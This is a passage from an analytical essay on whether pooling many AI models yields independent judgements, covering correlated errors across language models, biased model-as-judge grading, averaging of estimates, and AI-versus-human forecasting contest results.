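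Cortes and Lawrence give another reason not to aim for perfect agreement. Reviewers inevitably make some mistakes, and a little inconsistency can keep them from rejecting the same kind of paper every time. Several funders with different advisers similarly protect an unfashionable safety problem, if the advisers haven't all worked from the same list.

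## Crowds made of AI models

A funder who can find only three specialists to rate a research area could have a hundred AI models rate it in an afternoon. AI systems already compete in forecasting contests, and researchers use models to judge other models' answers. The best systems now forecast about as well as skilled people. But models often make the same mistakes, so asking a hundred of them yields fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

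### Why models share mistakes

Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so a false claim that is common online can end up in all of them. Many models are also modified versions of the same base model. Some developers train new models on other models' answers, which can pass on errors along with skills.

Most developers then train their models to give answers that people prefer. If people at different companies reward the same style and opinions, the models will become more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites some indirect evidence from Wu and colleagues, who found that the code a model writes is less varied than the code it learned from, and that the difference is larger in models with preference training. But that finding is about one model's repeated answers, not about differences between models.

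Forecasting systems can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same news source. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 65 bots that the platform ran itself in early 2026. They used the same prompt with different language models, and generally got their news from the same service. If that service misses a court ruling, the bots that rely on it will miss it too, whichever language model they use.

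### How often wrong models agree

Error agreement is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A question with four options has three wrong answers, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time. With ten options, this chance level is one ninth.

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Stanford's Helm, where 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent expected by chance.

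Error agreement was about 7 percentage points higher on Hugging Face, and 2 points higher on Helm, when two models came from the same company. It was 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture, which the researchers could check only on Hugging Face. More accurate models also had higher error agreement. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. If that pattern has continued, today's models share more of their errors than the models in the study did.

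Models from different companies can still make the same errors. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Factors other than shared training could also help explain these figures. The chance level assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one attracts 70 per cent of wrong answers and the others 20 and 10, two models with nothing in common will agree 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54 per cent of the time when both are wrong. People who took the same test would presumably share some wrong answers too. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, because two models that both give the right answer would then count as agreeing on a wrong one. A popular wrong option harms a vote as much as shared training does, because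 extra voters will tend to choose it too.

*Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. It used a more elaborate measure, which Kim and colleagues describe as adjusting for accuracy and using the probabilities that models give to every option, instead of only their final choices.

### A vote on Colombian law

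Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models could not search the web. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

The paper's 87 per cent may not measure the same thing as the 60 per cent on Helm, though it sounds much worse. Suppose five models get a question wrong, with four choosing B and one choosing C. The most popular wrong option has 80 per cent of the wrong answers, but only six of the ten possible pairs of models agree, which is 60 per cent. The paper does not define its 87 per cent precisely enough to show which kind of figure it is.

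A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. The average model scored only about 75 per cent, and just four of the 15 beat the vote. Someone who did not know which model was best would therefore have done nearly ten points better, on average, by polling them all than by picking one at random. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is thus too harsh. If the models' errors had been independent, though, the majority would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. Anyone with a few hundred questions whose answers are known can also use them to find a good model and rely on that instead of a vote.

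At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. This is poor evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the models collectively know the answers, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7 per cent of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

Some of the shared errors occurred because none of the models had the necessary evidence. Among the ten hardest questions, two depended on a government resolution whose text the prompt left out, and one concerned a court ruling that was too recent to be in the models' training data. On these questions, the models were like Dietrich and List's jurors, whose accuracy is limited by the evidence in front of them.

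The researchers also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. Claude Opus ended up closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. The researchers took this as a sign that ability matters more than who trained the model. However, they counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time must agree on at least 80 per cent of questions, however different their mistakes are. Kim and colleagues' measure avoids this by leaving out questions that either model got right.

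### Models as judges

Researchers often ask one model to mark another's answers, because experts are slow and expensive. The marks are wrong when the marking model shares the other model's mistakes and marks them as correct.

Suppose a judge model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. A weaker model answers 60 per cent correctly, all of them questions that the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on another 20 per cent, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those, the judge marks 12 points' worth of wrong answers as correct. The weaker model therefore scores 72 per cent. A stronger model answers 90 per cent correctly, including everything the judge gets right. The judge rejects the 10 points' worth of answers that only the stronger model got right but, at the same rate of shared errors, accepts 6 points' worth of wrong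 answers, so the stronger model scores 86 per cent. The measured gap between the two models is 14 points, while the true gap is 30.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used leading models as judges. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. The researchers recommend checking each judge against known answers, separately for each model it grades. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favour models that resemble them.

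AI judges can still rank models correctly. Manrique and colleagues had two models mark free-text answers against reference answers written by legal experts, so the judges did not have to rely on their own knowledge of the law. Human experts then scored a sample without knowing which model wrote each answer, and their ranking closely matched the judges' (correlation above 0.88). One judge, GLM 5.2, was also a contestant, but it does not seem to have favoured itself much, since it came fifth on the free-text questions and fourth on the multiple-choice ones.

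### Averaging models' estimates

Numerical errors can cancel when answers are combined, whereas a wrong multiple-choice answer can only be outvoted. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested how much numerical errors cancel, using questions such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 fairly small models and measured errors in powers of ten.

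They ran each model hundreds of times per question and split its errors into its average error on the question, which all its runs share, and the scatter of individual runs around that average. The scatter behaved like independent noise, so averaging removed it. But for a typical model the shared error made up 91 per cent of the variance, so averaging 30 runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the runs had been right on average for each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79 per cent.

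Thirty runs of one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent judgements, and thirty answers from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65. All 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, but this explained only about a sixth of the shared error. The rest could come from similar training text, the questions or, to a small extent, errors in the answer key.

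The researchers also let teams of five copies see one another's answers and revise twice. The spread of answers fell by 93 per cent, but the team's error fell only from 2.25 to 2.23 powers of ten. The Zurich students showed the same pattern, less strongly. In a second set of runs, the answers spread further apart when models saw only their own previous answer, but these models improved at least as much as those that saw their peers' answers. The small gain therefore seems to come from answering again, and the agreement from seeing others' answers.

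A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than the average team made up of copies of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. The models were small and had their reasoning modes switched off, so these figures may not hold for the leading systems.

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) included larger models and asked about real events. He had 15 models answer questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, without searching the web. His main test used 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, so no model could have read the outcome. The plain mean of the models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time.

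Douven then used 160 older questions to learn how much weight to give each model, and the weighted combination scored 0.241 on the 94 new ones. Nine of the 15 models got negative weights, so a high probability from one of them lowered the combined forecast. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48), but hardly at all with its accuracy. He concludes that the method works by using differences between the models' errors.

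More cautious forecasts can explain most of the improvement. The models were overconfident, so replacing the mean with 50 per cent on every question would have achieved seven eighths of it. A formula that used only two of the models, and whose forecasts always stayed between 27 and 73 per cent, scored 0.243, nearly as well as all 15. The weights also helped distinguish events that happened from events that didn't. Given one of each, the weighted forecast put the higher probability on the event that happened 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the mean. But a correlation of 0.48 across 15 models could easily be chance.

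Contest results have not settled how best to combine models either. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* compares developers' descriptions of about 40 bots with their scores. Bots that combined several models did no better than the rest, and bots that extremised their forecasts did somewhat worse, but neither result was statistically significant. Extremising would be expected to lower scores if the combined forecasts rested on the same evidence.

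### AI forecasters against people

Schoenegger and colleagues (2024) reported an early success for AI crowds. According to Douven, they took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 human forecasters. With so few questions, they could have detected only a large difference.

Douven's own comparison was much less favorable to the models. On 208 questions, the mean of his models scored 0.27, while Manifold's prices scored 0.13 (lower is better). He used prices from August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, so later news does not explain the gap. His explanation is that people who choose to trade on a question often know something about it and keep reacting to one another, whereas Schoenegger's volunteers each gave a forecast at a single point in time.

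The best AI forecasters now search for news, break questions into parts and combine several models. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research and other work, cites a system whose Brier score became 3.6 times worse without search.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench's questions cover data series, such as share prices, and events taken from forecasting platforms. In the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, several models make forecasts and another model weighs their reasoning. This system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from forecasting platforms.

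The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to use a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts made on different questions. It says this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it plans to collect new superforecaster predictions this autumn. Until then, "likely parity" is a fair description, though failing to find a difference between two groups is weaker evidence of parity than showing that they are equal.

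Metaculus made a more direct comparison on 99 questions from early 2026. Ten professional forecasters competed against a team of ten bots, which the organisers had selected by their scores on other questions. Each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities, or the average of their distributions for numerical questions. The bots scored −1.25, where zero is a tie. On a yes-or-no question, that score corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 1 per cent less probability than the professionals did, such as 59.3 per cent instead of 60. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20, which corresponds to 18 per cent less. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the bots' 2026 score was −4.87 to 2.37, so the professionals' lead could be due to chance.

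The Metaculus Cup is an open contest that people and AI systems enter together. In the spring, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September 2026 an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, the Hindustan Times reports. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours on it.

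This is impressive, but first place among hundreds of entrants on a few dozen questions takes luck as well as skill, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The cup's questions also resolve within about four months. None of these contests shows whether AI systems can predict when distant milestones will be reached. Models that learned from people's writing about AI may also have picked up the human tendency to underestimate progress.

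### An accurate model and its copies

AI systems can match the best human forecasters even if combining their forecasts adds little accuracy, because a forecaster's accuracy depends on the size of its errors, while the benefit of pooling depends on how much errors differ between forecasts. Suppose 30 people forecast a benchmark score. Each has a typical error of 6 points, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1. A model has a typical error of only 2 points, but the errors of separate runs have a correlation of 0.9. Neither the people nor the model tend to forecast too high or too low, and the people's errors are unrelated to the model's.

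| Forecast | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| One person | 6.0 |
| Mean of 30 people | 2.2 |
| One run of the model | 2.0 |
| Mean of 30 runs of the model | 1.9 |
| One run of the model, averaged with the mean of 30 people | 1.5 |

One run of the model is slightly more accurate than the whole human crowd. Adding 29 more runs barely improves the forecast, but adding the crowd's forecast improves it much more, because the crowd makes different errors from the model.

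Bots from different developers differ somewhat, and pooling a few of them seems to help. Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until performance levelled off at about 50 members. Much of that decline must come from adding weaker bots, but the good bots were also similar. Of the outside developers who answered a survey, the ten with the best results all used a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-5 for their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4.

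Pooling may have helped the bots more than the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot, yet the two teams scored almost the same. The professionals could read one another's forecasts and comments before the questions closed, so their individual forecasts probably already contained much of what pooling would have added.

Some developers look for models with unusual errors. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes two developers who included xAI's Grok in their bots' ensembles because its forecasts correlated weakly with those of the other models. One of these bots was the highest-placed open-source entry in Metaculus's spring contest, though nobody has shown that Grok was the reason.

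### People who consult the same models

Combining people's forecasts with a model's helps less if those people have already consulted the model, as many have. A forecaster at the British startup Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he treats the company's AI as another professional forecaster. *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made people's forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

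Improving each person's forecast does not always improve the crowd's. In the example above, suppose each of the 30 people averages her own forecast with the model's. Her typical error falls from 6 points to 3.2, and the crowd's falls from 2.2 to 1.5. If the model's typical error were 5 points instead of 2, each person's error would still fall, to 3.9, but the crowd's would rise to 2.7. The crowd's error rises whenever the model's typical error is above about 3.7 points. Nobody in the crowd would notice, because each person's own forecasts would have improved.

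Crowds also influence bots. A bot that finds a market price of 60 per cent and answers 62 has mostly repeated the traders' view. Averaging the bot's forecast with the price then counts that view twice. If the traders have also been reading the bot's forecasts, the two can seem to confirm each other without any new information. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. ForecastBench takes some of its questions from public markets and lets contestants use outside tools, so some of its leading systems' accuracy may come from human traders' forecasts.

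Copying a crowd does not reliably make a good forecaster. In Metaculus's survey, bots that looked up similar questions or markets scored somewhat higher, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the 33 features tested. *AI Forecasting in 2026* describes another experiment, in which Metaculus optimised a bot's prompt to bring its forecasts close to the human crowd's. In a later live contest, the optimised bot scored 2.76 points per question, while the same bot with its original prompt scored 4.71.

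Researchers have measured the lack of diversity among models more directly than its effect on people who use them. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues cite, found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers' rankings were unrelated, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so any sensible employer would have rejected them. But an applicant whom one model underrated could not rely on another model to rate them more accurately.

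The forecasting experiment with 991 people shows how such a loss could go unnoticed, since a gain in average accuracy does not show whether people's errors became more alike. Organisers could check by keeping the answers people gave before consulting a model, as a Delphi panel can keep its first round. They could also average those answers with the model's forecast themselves.
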